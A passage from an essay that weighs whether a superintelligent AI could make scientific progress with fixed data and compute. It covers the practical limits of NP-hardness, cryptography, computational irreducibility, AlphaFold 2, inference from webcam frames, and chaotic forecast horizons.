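5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five were true, even very capable AI would change little. Gwern considers each questionable or false, though some of his replies are weaker when compute and data stay the same.

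Gwern responds to the claim that most tasks are hard by arguing that the proofs of hardness concern exact answers to the worst possible instances. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take about a trillion steps to sort a million items if they arrive in an unlucky order. Programmers use it anyway because it normally takes only tens of millions of steps and is usually faster than methods with a better worst-case guarantee. Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst ones in Adams's third example, finding values that make a logical expression true. Gwern cites a satellite-planning problem with about 20 million yes-or-no variables and 70 million conditions on them. Jussi Rintanen's planning program found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to write the problem out in logical form, and never had to undo a choice.

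Approximate answers are often good enough. Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. Nobody has proved that it is the shortest, but the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a proof that it is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest one, a difference too small to matter to an airline or delivery company.

People can also change a problem to suit the solver. In one of Gwern's examples, a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a human worker can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. In another, a self-driving car makes up for poor vision with laser sensors, but these would collect extra data, which the question rules out. The robot's floor markings also require physical work. A reasoner with only a computer and an archive can still choose an easier question, such as how to find any molecule that blocks a protein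 instead of the best one.

Gwern answers the claim that the best agent gets only slightly ahead by pointing out that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two programs may both take a number of steps proportional to N^2 while one is a thousand times faster, because it is better written or runs on specialised chips. With hardware held fixed, only the better code counts. How much it helps depends on how fast the work grows with N. A thousand-fold gain makes the largest solvable problem about 32 times larger if the work grows as N^2, but adds only about ten units if it grows as 2^N. So Gwern's point doesn't refute the claim for problems where the work still grows exponentially.

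Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that P ≠ NP "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines." He argues that robots could defeat people with imperfect methods, as long as those methods were better than ours.

Small advantages matter most in contests. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. The gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If no games were drawn, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A trader with a slightly better forecast or a shipping firm with slightly shorter routes can beat rivals in the same way. This is a good argument against the view that complexity makes AI harmless, but it has less to do with science, because one research group's slight lead over another doesn't make a disease curable.

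Gwern's last reply, that small gains accumulate, applies more directly to science. If a project has ten stages and its output is proportional to the product of how well each one goes, doing every stage 10% better yields about 2.6 times as much.

### 81,998 bars and one encryption key

Large travelling salesman problems are a fair test of how much NP-hardness matters in practice. In March 2025 William Cook, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, and three colleagues finished proving that they had found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the university's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The number of 128-bit AES keys has only 39 digits, yet breaking AES is still infeasible, so the size of a search space is a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

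Finding the shortest tour was easier than proving that it was the shortest. Helsgaun, one of the three colleagues, had a tour within 0.1% of the shortest about an hour after he received the distances. By the next day he had the one that turned out to be the shortest. Proving that no shorter tour existed took until March.

For the proof, the team used a program called Concorde, which begins with an easier problem in which a road can be partly used. The fractions at each stop must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Every real tour meets this rule, so the length of the best fractional answer is a lower limit on the length of the shortest tour. Concorde then raises this limit by adding rules that every real tour meets but the current answer doesn't. When progress stalls, it picks a road and splits the problem into tours that use it and tours that don't. Once the lower limit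 in every branch reaches the length of the best known tour, no shorter tour can exist.

The computation took about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. In 2021 the team had needed about 97 years for 57,912 Dutch monuments. The Korean problem had about 40% more stops, but the team had found better ways to combine Helsgaun's program with Concorde and chose each split more carefully. The search needed 2,121 subproblems, compared with 386,025 for the Dutch one. The team asks whether it was just lucky with this example, which is possible because the difficulty of these problems doesn't depend only on their size. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists one with only 33,708 cities for which no one has proved that the best known tour is the shortest.

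The result also counts against an earlier view of his own that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He held that, if P differs from NP, improvements on some problems will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". That does not follow, because P ≠ NP would rule out a method that is fast and exact on every instance but still allow better and better methods for the instances people actually have. Yampolskiy adds that plenty of solvable problems remain at every level of difficulty.

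Finding an AES key is a far smaller problem than Rintanen's satellite problem, yet no published method comes close to solving it. The search can be written as a logical expression with 128 unknown bits and some thousands of variables for the intermediate steps. The satellite problem was easy because many plans would work and each sensible choice pointed to the next. AES removes such clues by mixing every bit of the key into every bit of the output.

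A 30-bit gain would leave 2^98 keys to try, which would take about 10 trillion years at a billion keys a second. Nobody has found a gain anywhere near that size. The best known attack on the full cipher that needs only the encrypted traffic and its matching plain text is only a few times faster than trying every key.

People trust AES mainly because skilled people have tried to break it for about 25 years and failed. Adams credits the mathematics of complexity for people's confidence in ciphers, but no theorem guarantees that AES is secure, even if P differs from NP. An NP-hard problem may be easy in nearly every instance, and a cipher that was easy to break with nearly every key would be useless. The failed attempts to break AES are strong evidence that it is secure, but they are the same kind of evidence as Casado's thirty years without a formula for churning fluids.

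Attackers rarely need to guess the key. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, including tampering with computers during delivery, tapping cables between data centres and obtaining keys by legal order. A wall built from ciphers, as Adams proposes, would be only as strong as the people and machines that hold the keys. But all these methods give the attacker new information. An AI that had only the encrypted message would still have to break the cipher.

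### Which scientific problems have usable structure?

Scientific problems aren't designed to be hard, and one in chemistry recently proved easier than it looked. Bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia with an enzyme called nitrogenase. The reaction takes place at the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms. The cluster's electrons interact so strongly that some researchers thought ordinary computers couldn't simulate it, and it became a standard test problem for quantum computers. The usual model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, with up to two electrons in each orbital. There are more than 10^35 ways to arrange the electrons, and an exact quantum description needs a number for each arrangement.

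Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the lowest energy of this model on ordinary computers. They put their error at about one kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy chemists usually want. An earlier calculation with one of the same methods had an estimated error of about 63. They realised that the model has many competing states, most of them fairly simple, so the main difficulty was choosing the right one. They generated 78,750 starting guesses, kept 840 after a test that needed little computation, and then narrowed those down in rounds, using more computationally demanding methods each time.

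An insight into the problem's structure, with no new measurements, made an apparently hopeless calculation possible, which is close to what believers in superintelligence expect. The calculation still took about 2.8 million hours of processor time. Zhai and colleagues estimate that their most rigorous method alone would have needed about 4 billion hours to reach the same accuracy. They avoided most of that by extrapolating from runs that needed less computation, and they acknowledge that no formal theory supports the extrapolation. The model also leaves out most of the enzyme, and the cluster's energy at rest does not explain how it breaks nitrogen apart.

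The approximate answers Gwern describes may not be accurate enough for chemistry. The total energy of the model is about 22,140 hartrees, a unit of energy chemists use for electrons. An error of 0.05% would be excellent in a delivery route, but here it would be nearly 7,000 times too large for an answer accurate to one kilocalorie per mole, or 0.0016 hartrees. Errors partly cancel when chemists compare similar molecules, but many questions still depend on tiny differences between large numbers.

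Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, gives a reason to expect that chemistry problems generally have structure a solver can use. Distant parts of a molecule barely affect each other, so a calculation only has to track quantum effects over short distances. Garnet Chan also worked on the FeMo-cofactor calculation, so the two works are not independent. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) reached a compatible conclusion about the lowest energies of molecules, finding no evidence that typical problems are exponentially harder for ordinary computers than for quantum ones.

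Some important calculations are slow for the more ordinary reason that they repeat a slow step many times. Chan explains that to predict how tightly a drug binds to a protein, chemists have to simulate about 100 billionths of a second of motion. This takes about 100 million steps, each with a new calculation of energies and forces, so finishing in about a day means spending no more than a millisecond on each step. Chemists usually have methods that are accurate enough, but those methods are much too slow. A billion-fold speedup would be enough even for a method that now takes 11 days per step. More efficient methods would therefore be very valuable here, even if nobody ever solved an NP-hard problem quickly.

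Some problems in nature look more like ciphers. In a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet, some neighbouring atoms tend to line up and others tend to point in opposite directions, so no arrangement fits all these tendencies. Finding the arrangement with the lowest energy is NP-hard in general, and the disorder leaves few patterns to exploit. But a real spin glass doesn't reach that arrangement either. It gets stuck in one of many others with slightly more energy, and physicists need to understand those to explain how the material behaves.

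## Must nature be simulated step by step?

Often a scientist only wants to know what a system will do, given its rules and starting point, rather than to find the best arrangement of something. Casado thinks the only way to find out is to compute every step. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has defended a general version of this view since the early 1980s. He believes that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict what they will do with much less computation than it takes to follow them step by step.

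### A planet's orbit and Rule 30

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram uses the orbit of an idealised planet as an example of a system whose future can be calculated without simulating every step. Suppose the planet circles its star at a steady speed once every 365.25 days. To find where it will be in a million days, we could move it forward one day at a time, a million times. Dividing a million by 365.25 is quicker, and shows that the planet will have finished 2,737 circuits and covered about 306 degrees of the next. A date a billion times further away takes hardly any more work, because the number of days has only nine more digits.

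Wolfram's favourite candidate for a system with no shortcut is Rule 30. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell below it takes the opposite colour to the left-hand neighbour. If both are white, the cell below copies the left-hand neighbour. A single black cell, written here as 1, produces this pattern:

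```
. . . . 1 . . . .
. . . 1 1 1 . . .
. . 1 1 . . 1 . .
. 1 1 . 1 1 1 1 .
1 1 . . 1 . . . 1
```

The centre column of Rule 30 starts black, black, white, black, black, and then looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that it doesn't settle into a repeating pattern in the first billion steps. Finding the colour of its nth cell by running the rule takes about n^2 cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. He offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the column, including whether finding the nth cell's colour always takes at least about n operations. He strongly suspects that it does, but nobody has proved it.

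Rule 150, which is nearly identical to Rule 30, has a simple shortcut. Rule 30 amounts to adding the values of three neighbouring cells, plus the product of the middle and right-hand ones, and checking whether the total is odd. Rule 150 leaves out the product. To find the nth cell in the column next to its centre column, one writes n in binary and checks whether the number of zeros at the end is odd or even. For the billionth cell, this requires checking at most 30 digits.

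Mathematicians are still looking for something similar in Rule 30. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives an exact formula for a related system, Rule 22, but not for Rule 30. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out the simplest kind of shortcut. A machine that reads the binary digits of n from right to left and gives the colour of the nth centre cell would need at least 8,191 internal states, whereas four are enough for the Rule 150 column. This doesn't answer Wolfram's question, because a shortcut could take another form.

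A shortcut may exist even if people have long failed to find one. Until the 1990s, people assumed that nobody could calculate a distant digit of π without calculating all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a method that skips the earlier digits, although it still takes at least about n operations to find the nth digit.

### What irreducibility would rule out

Irreducibility is different from chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements ruin the forecast. Rule 30 has no measurement errors, because its starting row and rule are known exactly. Wolfram explains in *A New Kind of Science* that an irreducible system takes a great deal of work to predict even with complete information.

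In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram answers the title's question with "inevitably and firmly no". He regards every natural process as a computation. Brains and AI systems also compute, but he believes that their computations are no more sophisticated than nature's and so can't consistently reach the outcome of a natural process in fewer steps than the process itself takes.

This reasoning has a gap because equal sophistication doesn't imply an equal number of steps. Two computers may be able to run exactly the same programs while one needs far fewer steps to reach a particular answer. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut, but it doesn't establish whether simulating the weather, a cell or even Rule 30 is among them.

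Even if the computation in Wolfram's prize question is "irreducible", there may also be a much more efficient way to do it. Suppose Wolfram is right that finding the nth cell takes at least about n operations. The direct method takes about n^2, or 10^18 for the billionth cell, so a method that took 10^9 would be a billion times more efficient and still within his limit. He expects that some improvement on n^2 is possible.

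He also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then asked it to continue patterns it hadn't seen. It did well where the behaviour was simple, but otherwise got the details wrong. Wolfram attributes such failures to irreducibility. However, calculating a block 64 cells wide and 64 steps long directly takes only 4,096 cell updates, while a network of this size performs at least hundreds of thousands of operations. Since the network was already doing more work than the direct method, we can learn little from its failure about whether a method that needs less computation exists. The result does support Casado's narrower complaint that AI is an inefficient way to run a simulation when the rules are already known.

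People often don't need to predict every detail of a system. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler rules that describe the large-scale behaviour of cellular automata. One example is Rule 146, which looks random at the level of individual cells. They divided its cells into groups of three, counted a group as black only if all three cells were black, and looked at every third step. The groups exactly follow a much simpler rule: a group is black only if it and both its neighbours were black three steps earlier. A run of 21 black groups with white groups on either side therefore loses one group from each end every three steps, so we can work out without tracking individual cells that it disappears after 33 steps.

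Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple description of this kind for 240 of the 256 simplest cellular automata. Rule 30 was one of the 16 exceptions, though they couldn't tell whether it has no such description or they lacked the computing power to find one. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they considered proven irreducible. The simple description they found for it is true but not useful, because it records only that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start.

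*Prediction* (2010) points out that an office contains roughly 10^25 air molecules, and nobody can predict the path of any of them beyond a few collisions. An engineer can still calculate the air pressure from the temperature and the amount of air. This is Shapira's point about walking to the kitchen, and Wolfram partly agrees with it. He thinks that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that are easy to predict, and that science has mostly studied these. He and Shapira disagree about how often the questions people most want answered fall into such pockets.

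### Why protein folding looked so hard

Protein folding is the best test so far, because the best method does not use a simulation, even though the problem seemed to need one. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The problem is to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids.

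In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. In a common version of his calculation, each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, which gives 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying them all would take more than 10^27 years, even at ten trillion shapes a second, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Levinthal concluded that the chain must follow some path to its shape. As with the bars in South Korea, a huge number of possibilities didn't make the problem hopeless.

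Computer scientists had a more serious reason for doubt. In 1998 two groups proved that a simplified version of the problem is NP-hard. In this version, each amino acid sits on a point of a grid and either avoids water or doesn't. The best shape is the one that brings the most water-avoiding amino acids next to each other.

But a cell presumably has no fast method for NP-hard problems either. A protein whose best shape was that hard to find would get stuck in some other shape, as a spin glass does, and natural selection tends to remove proteins that don't fold reliably. The proof covers the full set of possible chains, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for the ones living things use, which biologists mostly care about.

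The most direct approach is molecular dynamics, in which a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom very slightly and repeats. Chan gave a rate of a million steps for each billionth of a second of drug binding. At that rate, simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second would take a trillion steps. If each step took a millisecond to compute, the simulation would take about 32 years.

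Special hardware can make it possible to simulate the folding of small proteins. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research, which had built a supercomputer for the purpose, published simulations of 12 proteins folding and unfolding. The largest had only 80 amino acids, while many proteins have several hundred. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives two further reasons why simulation made slow progress: a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and accurate models of the forces are hard to build. More computing power alone would not have solved the second problem.

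### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, built by the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. It starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may fold badly unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, such pairs tend to change together, so matching changes suggest which parts of the chain are close together in the folded protein.

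A neural network then keeps two tables, one of the related sequences and one of what it has computed about each pair of amino acids. It updates them in 48 rounds, using each to improve the other. Some of these updates compare three amino acids at a time, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

The last part of the network turns the tables into a shape. It treats the amino acids as separate rigid pieces, starts them all at the same point and moves them into position. AlphaFold 2 then feeds this shape back into the network and repeats the process to improve the prediction. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. For a protein with 384 amino acids, one network takes about a minute on a single graphics processor, not counting the database search.

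DeepMind trained the network on shapes from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that scientists have measured. It then used a trained network to predict the shapes of 355,993 proteins with no measured structure, and added those predictions to the training examples for a final network. Jumper and colleagues found that this improved accuracy considerably. They had added no new measurements of shapes, so the gain came from making better use of existing records, which took more computation.

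Researchers measure progress with a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that accuracy improved slowly until 2016, with entrants still unable to predict the difficult proteins well, and then improved more in 2018 and 2020.

The first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest on proteins with no known structure to copy from. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total score as 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second team 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of the proteins behind smell and taste. These totals measure each entrant's lead over that year's field, and the two contests used different proteins, so the totals don't show how much AlphaFold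 improved from 2018 to 2020.

Errors in distance are easier to interpret. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The next best method had a median error of 2.8, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. (These figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each protein.)

### Did AlphaFold 2 need more data and compute?

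DeepMind's two entries come close to the comparison this question needs, because the measured structures available for training hardly changed between them. DeepMind trained the first AlphaFold on a March 2018 copy of the Protein Data Bank, according to its 2020 paper, and trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released up to 30 April 2018. The archive grows by less than 10% a year, so those six weeks added about 1%.

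| | AlphaFold (2018) | AlphaFold 2 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest measured structures used in training | March 2018 | April 2018 |
| Hardware used to train one network | 8 graphics processors for about 5 days | 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about 11 days |
| Processor-days | about 40 | about 1,400 |
| Median score on the hardest proteins | just under 60 | 87 |

The scores in the last row are on a 100-point scale called GDT, which measures how many amino acids are close to their true positions. DeepMind published both scores, but they come from two contests that used different proteins.

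AlphaFold 2 also had more protein sequences to search. Jumper and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing two large databases, which contain many sequences from microbes in soil and seawater. The average score fell by 6.1 points, much less than the gap of about 27 points between the two versions. Most of the sequences in the larger database dated from 2017, so they were available before the first contest.

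Compute grew much more. Training one AlphaFold 2 network took about 35 times as many processor-days as training one for the first AlphaFold. The ratio of operations is uncertain because the two versions ran on different kinds of processor, and the processor-day counts exclude the experiments DeepMind ran while developing its designs. So AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that a better system can get far more out of nearly the same measurements, but not that it could have done so with the same compute.

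Later work suggests that the design mattered a great deal. Academic researchers rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as an open program called OpenFold. When they trained it on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, it was nearly as accurate as when they used the full set. The first AlphaFold had learned from about 29,000 pieces of protein, so a shortage of measured shapes can't have been its main limitation. OpenFold also gained most of its accuracy early in training, so the extra hardware is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

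### Was the success foreseeable?

Yudkowsky has argued that AI's success with proteins was predictable. Proteins in living things fold reliably, and evolution found them through small random changes and selection. If a tiny change to a protein usually gave it a completely different shape, evolution could hardly have improved proteins gradually. The relation between sequence and shape must therefore be fairly regular, and a machine with enough data and compute should be able to learn it.

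Shapira extends this argument to whole cells. The same piece of DNA works in a parent and a child despite the differences between them, so he thinks there must be a reason it works that an AI could learn. The full explanation might run to 50 pages, too much for a person to hold in mind but not for a machine.

One critic of Yudkowsky's argument replies that evolution is an inefficient algorithm. It ran for billions of years, testing enormous numbers of organisms at once and discarding the failures. Its success shows that some proteins fold well, but not that anyone can predict their shapes with a reasonable amount of computation. The critic adds that natural proteins are a tiny, repetitive subset of all possible proteins, with perhaps a few thousand basic shapes, and that AlphaFold works because its training stored a huge amount of information about that subset. In the critic's view, nobody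 has solved the general folding problem, and a program specialised in natural proteins will fail on others.

The critic is right that evolution's success doesn't by itself imply prediction is easy. A protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes a trillion steps to simulate. But Yudkowsky's argument has more support than the critic allows. Biologists have known for decades that proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes, and that kind of regularity lets a network learn from examples. The failure outside natural proteins also matters less than it seems. Most random chains don't settle into one stable shape, so there is often no single correct shape to predict. Jumper and colleagues report high accuracy even on natural proteins with shapes unlike any in the training data.

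Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. AlphaFold 2 is strong evidence against that view, but it also went beyond what Yudkowsky argued at the time. He says he claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins chosen because they fold in a simple way, and he expected natural proteins to be harder. His narrower claim is still relevant to engineering, since someone designing a new protein can avoid chains whose shapes are hard to predict.

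The argument from evolution also doesn't apply to every science. Natural selection favours proteins that keep their shape despite small disturbances, and something similar may be true of much of the machinery in a cell, but no similar process favours predictable behaviour in churning fluids. AlphaFold's success is therefore a better reason to expect progress in biology than progress on the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, Casado's example.

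### What the sceptics still have right

AlphaFold 2 learned from laboratory measurements. By 2021, scientists had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, and each structure could take months or years. At six months each, they would have taken 50,000 years of work. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of such measurements and on earlier statistical methods. A superintelligence in 1970 with the same network design would have had very few structures to train it on.

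*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of work, laboratories had measured the positions of only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold predicted the positions of most of the others without new experiments, though not all of its predictions were reliable.

AlphaFold 2 also depends on evolutionary data in the form of related protein sequences. Its accuracy drops substantially when it can find fewer than about 30 of them, and beyond about 100, extra sequences help only a little. A protein with few known relatives is therefore harder for it to predict, even if the physics of its folding is no more complicated.

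Casado could add that AlphaFold predicts a protein chain's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, so it doesn't meet his test of simulating a nonlinear system for longer than conventional methods can. He would be right, but most biologists who wanted the shape didn't need to know how the chain folded, so they could skip a calculation that had seemed to require a trillion steps.

Wolfram likewise accepts that neural networks have found pockets of reducibility in proteins that people didn't know about. He thinks they succeed partly because people judge them on whether the general shape looks right, and he shows complicated proteins for which the predictions are much worse. That is a fair warning about difficult proteins, but the typical error is smaller than the width of an atom, so the typical prediction gets far more than the general shape right.

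AlphaFold 2's limits are clearer when a protein moves. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, but it predicts the one most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. It is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins. Even a perfect static shape doesn't show how fast an enzyme works or how tightly a drug binds to it.

By 2025, researchers had made progress on some of these problems. The assessors of the 2024 CASP contest considered predicting the shapes of single protein units largely solved, but found that entrants still had trouble with RNA, antibodies attached to their targets, and molecules that take several shapes. Boltz-2, a 2025 model from researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion, predicts how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. Its developers reported that on some tests it came close to the accuracy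 of careful physical simulations while running about 1,000 times faster.

Microsoft's BioEmu, published the same year, predicts the range of shapes a protein takes and how much time it spends in each. It can produce thousands of samples an hour on one graphics processor. But its developers trained it on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation, about 200 trillion steps at Chan's rate, as well as on measured and predicted structures and hundreds of thousands of laboratory measurements of protein stability. Most of the step-by-step simulation had to happen once, before training, so that later users could skip it. BioEmu doesn't predict how quickly a protein changes shape, so a researcher who needs to know that still has to simulate or measure it.

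## How much can a better reasoner learn or predict from the same data?

AlphaFold 2 got much more out of nearly the same measurements than its predecessor. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook far more information than that in what they see. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he claimed that a superintelligence looking through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

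### Three frames of a falling apple

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, and within about six weeks people have received 4.2 million bits, which they decode as a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and more follow. By thinking hard about each one, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, and they eventually outwit the senders. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations.

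He accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeated data add nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. But a webcam easily provides enough bits to pick one theory out of a billion. That takes 30 halvings, and one uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits.

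But most of those bits may have nothing to do with the question. To compare two theories, a reasoner multiplies the odds it gave them beforehand by the ratio of the probabilities that the theories assign to the new data. If both theories assign the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however intelligent the reasoner is. So the frames can help only if rival theories predict different pictures.

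Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity predict almost the same motion for a falling apple. Suppose someone drops an apple just as a camera running at 30 frames a second takes its first frame. The apple has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third. Over those 22 millimetres, the two theories' predictions differ by less than the width of an atom. The three frames can't even show whether the apple's acceleration is constant, because any three heights measured at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration.

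A computational physicist known as titotal lists other explanations that fit equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an object outside the picture with about 10^25 times the mass of anything in it. Filming two apples side by side would make his explanation look less plausible, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If they weighed 100 grams each and floated half a metre apart in empty space, each would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The figure titotal gives is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it.

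titotal also invited readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about where they came from.

titotal is testing a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. A reasoner with infinite computing power could list every theory that a computer can simulate, so general relativity would be under consideration before anyone switched the camera on. In that sense Yudkowsky is right, but the frames contribute almost nothing. His standard for how much anyone could learn is also an ideal method called Solomonoff induction, which weighs all such theories at once and favours simple ones, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. No computer could run it, so it can't show what is possible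 on the same hardware.

Even in the story, some of the progress comes from new data. After ten years of thinking about the first picture, the world's scientists still have two leading theories, one describing objects in a five-dimensional space and the other a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to reject the automaton.

Yudkowsky's broader point, that people are slow to use the data they already have, has better support. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by 38 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. Astronomers therefore had one of the main clues to general relativity for 56 years before Einstein used the theory to explain the discrepancy in 1915. A better reasoner might have found the theory decades earlier. But an unseen planet close to the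 Sun would also have explained the discrepancy, and several astronomers spent years looking for one.

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that a few webcam frames may or may not be enough to deduce general relativity, but that the internet is almost certainly more than enough to train an AI to a superhuman level. That may be right about skill, but a system that became a better chemist than any person by studying the internet could still be unable to choose between two theories if nobody has made an observation that distinguishes them.

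### Small samples and hidden causes

Chance also limits what a reasoner can learn from data. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 52%, and researchers give it to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Chance will typically shift the measured difference between the groups by about 7 percentage points, so the researchers can't reliably detect the 2-point benefit. This typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. To reduce it to half a point, the researchers would need 20,000 patients in each group, 200 times as many.

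For some simple problems, statisticians know exactly how much a better method can add. Suppose repeated measurements scatter around the true value in a bell curve. One could estimate that value with the median (the middle measurement) or the average. In a large sample, switching from the median to the average improves the estimate as much as collecting 57% more measurements would. No other unbiased method, meaning one that neither overshoots nor undershoots on average, has a smaller typical error.

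In a real trial, a better reasoner may be able to explain some of the variation in patients' outcomes. If age and other illnesses account for half of that variation, adjusting for them reduces the error as much as doubling the number of patients would. A weaker analyst with the same files might miss this. But once the better reasoner has used everything in the files that helps explain the outcomes, the remaining error again shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients.

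More data of the same kind can't show which of two explanations is right if both would produce the same data. Suppose 400 of 500 people who take a vitamin supplement are healthy, compared with 300 of 500 who don't. The supplement may work, or it may do nothing and careful people may be both healthier and more likely to take it. The second explanation gives exactly the same numbers if 90% of careful people and 50% of others are healthy, and three-quarters of the people who take the supplement are careful, compared with a quarter of those who don't.

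| Explanation | Healthy in the records (supplement / none) | Healthy if a coin toss decides who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplement works | 80% / 60% | 80% / 60% |
| Careful people choose it | 80% / 60% | 70% / 70% |

Records on a million people would show the same 80% and 60%. A superintelligence might be ingenious enough to get round this without new measurements, for example by noticing that a factory fire stopped deliveries one year and checking whether people's health got worse. If the records contain nothing like that, someone has to run the trial. Intelligence can help to choose a good trial, but then the data are no longer fixed.

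### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements can grow until the forecast is useless, even when the reasoner knows exactly how the system works. The time this takes is called the forecast horizon.

The computer scientist Curry Guinn used chaos to answer claims like Pearson's that AI could be billions of times smarter than people. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, argued that cognition exists mainly to predict the future and plan for it, so a mind that can't see much further ahead isn't much more intelligent. His main example is an object that moves along a line according to this rule:

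x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9

The object's next position is the square of its current position minus 1.9. Starting from 0.5 metres, it moves to −1.65, 0.82, and −1.22, and it never settles into a repeating pattern. Guinn compared the true path with a forecast that started one ångström away. The forecast stayed accurate for 49 steps. When he made the starting measurement a million times more accurate, the forecast stayed accurate for 74 steps.

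The reason is that errors multiply. If the measured position is off by a small amount e, squaring it makes the next position off by about 2xe. Some steps therefore shrink the error and others almost quadruple it. Let g be the average factor per step. After t steps the error is about e × g^t, and the forecast fails when this reaches some tolerance D. Solving for the horizon T gives

T = log(D/e) / log(g)

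Making the measurement F times more accurate therefore adds log(F)/log(g) steps. In Guinn's example, a million-fold improvement added 25 steps, so g is about 1.74. A billion-fold improvement would add about 37 steps, extending the horizon from 49 to about 86, and a second billion-fold improvement would add only about 37 more.

Guinn also considered a measurement accurate to the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, which he took to be the smallest measurable distance. At that accuracy, the horizon was only 3.14 times as long as at one ångström. He got a similar result for three bodies moving under each other's gravity, where the same improvement extended the horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

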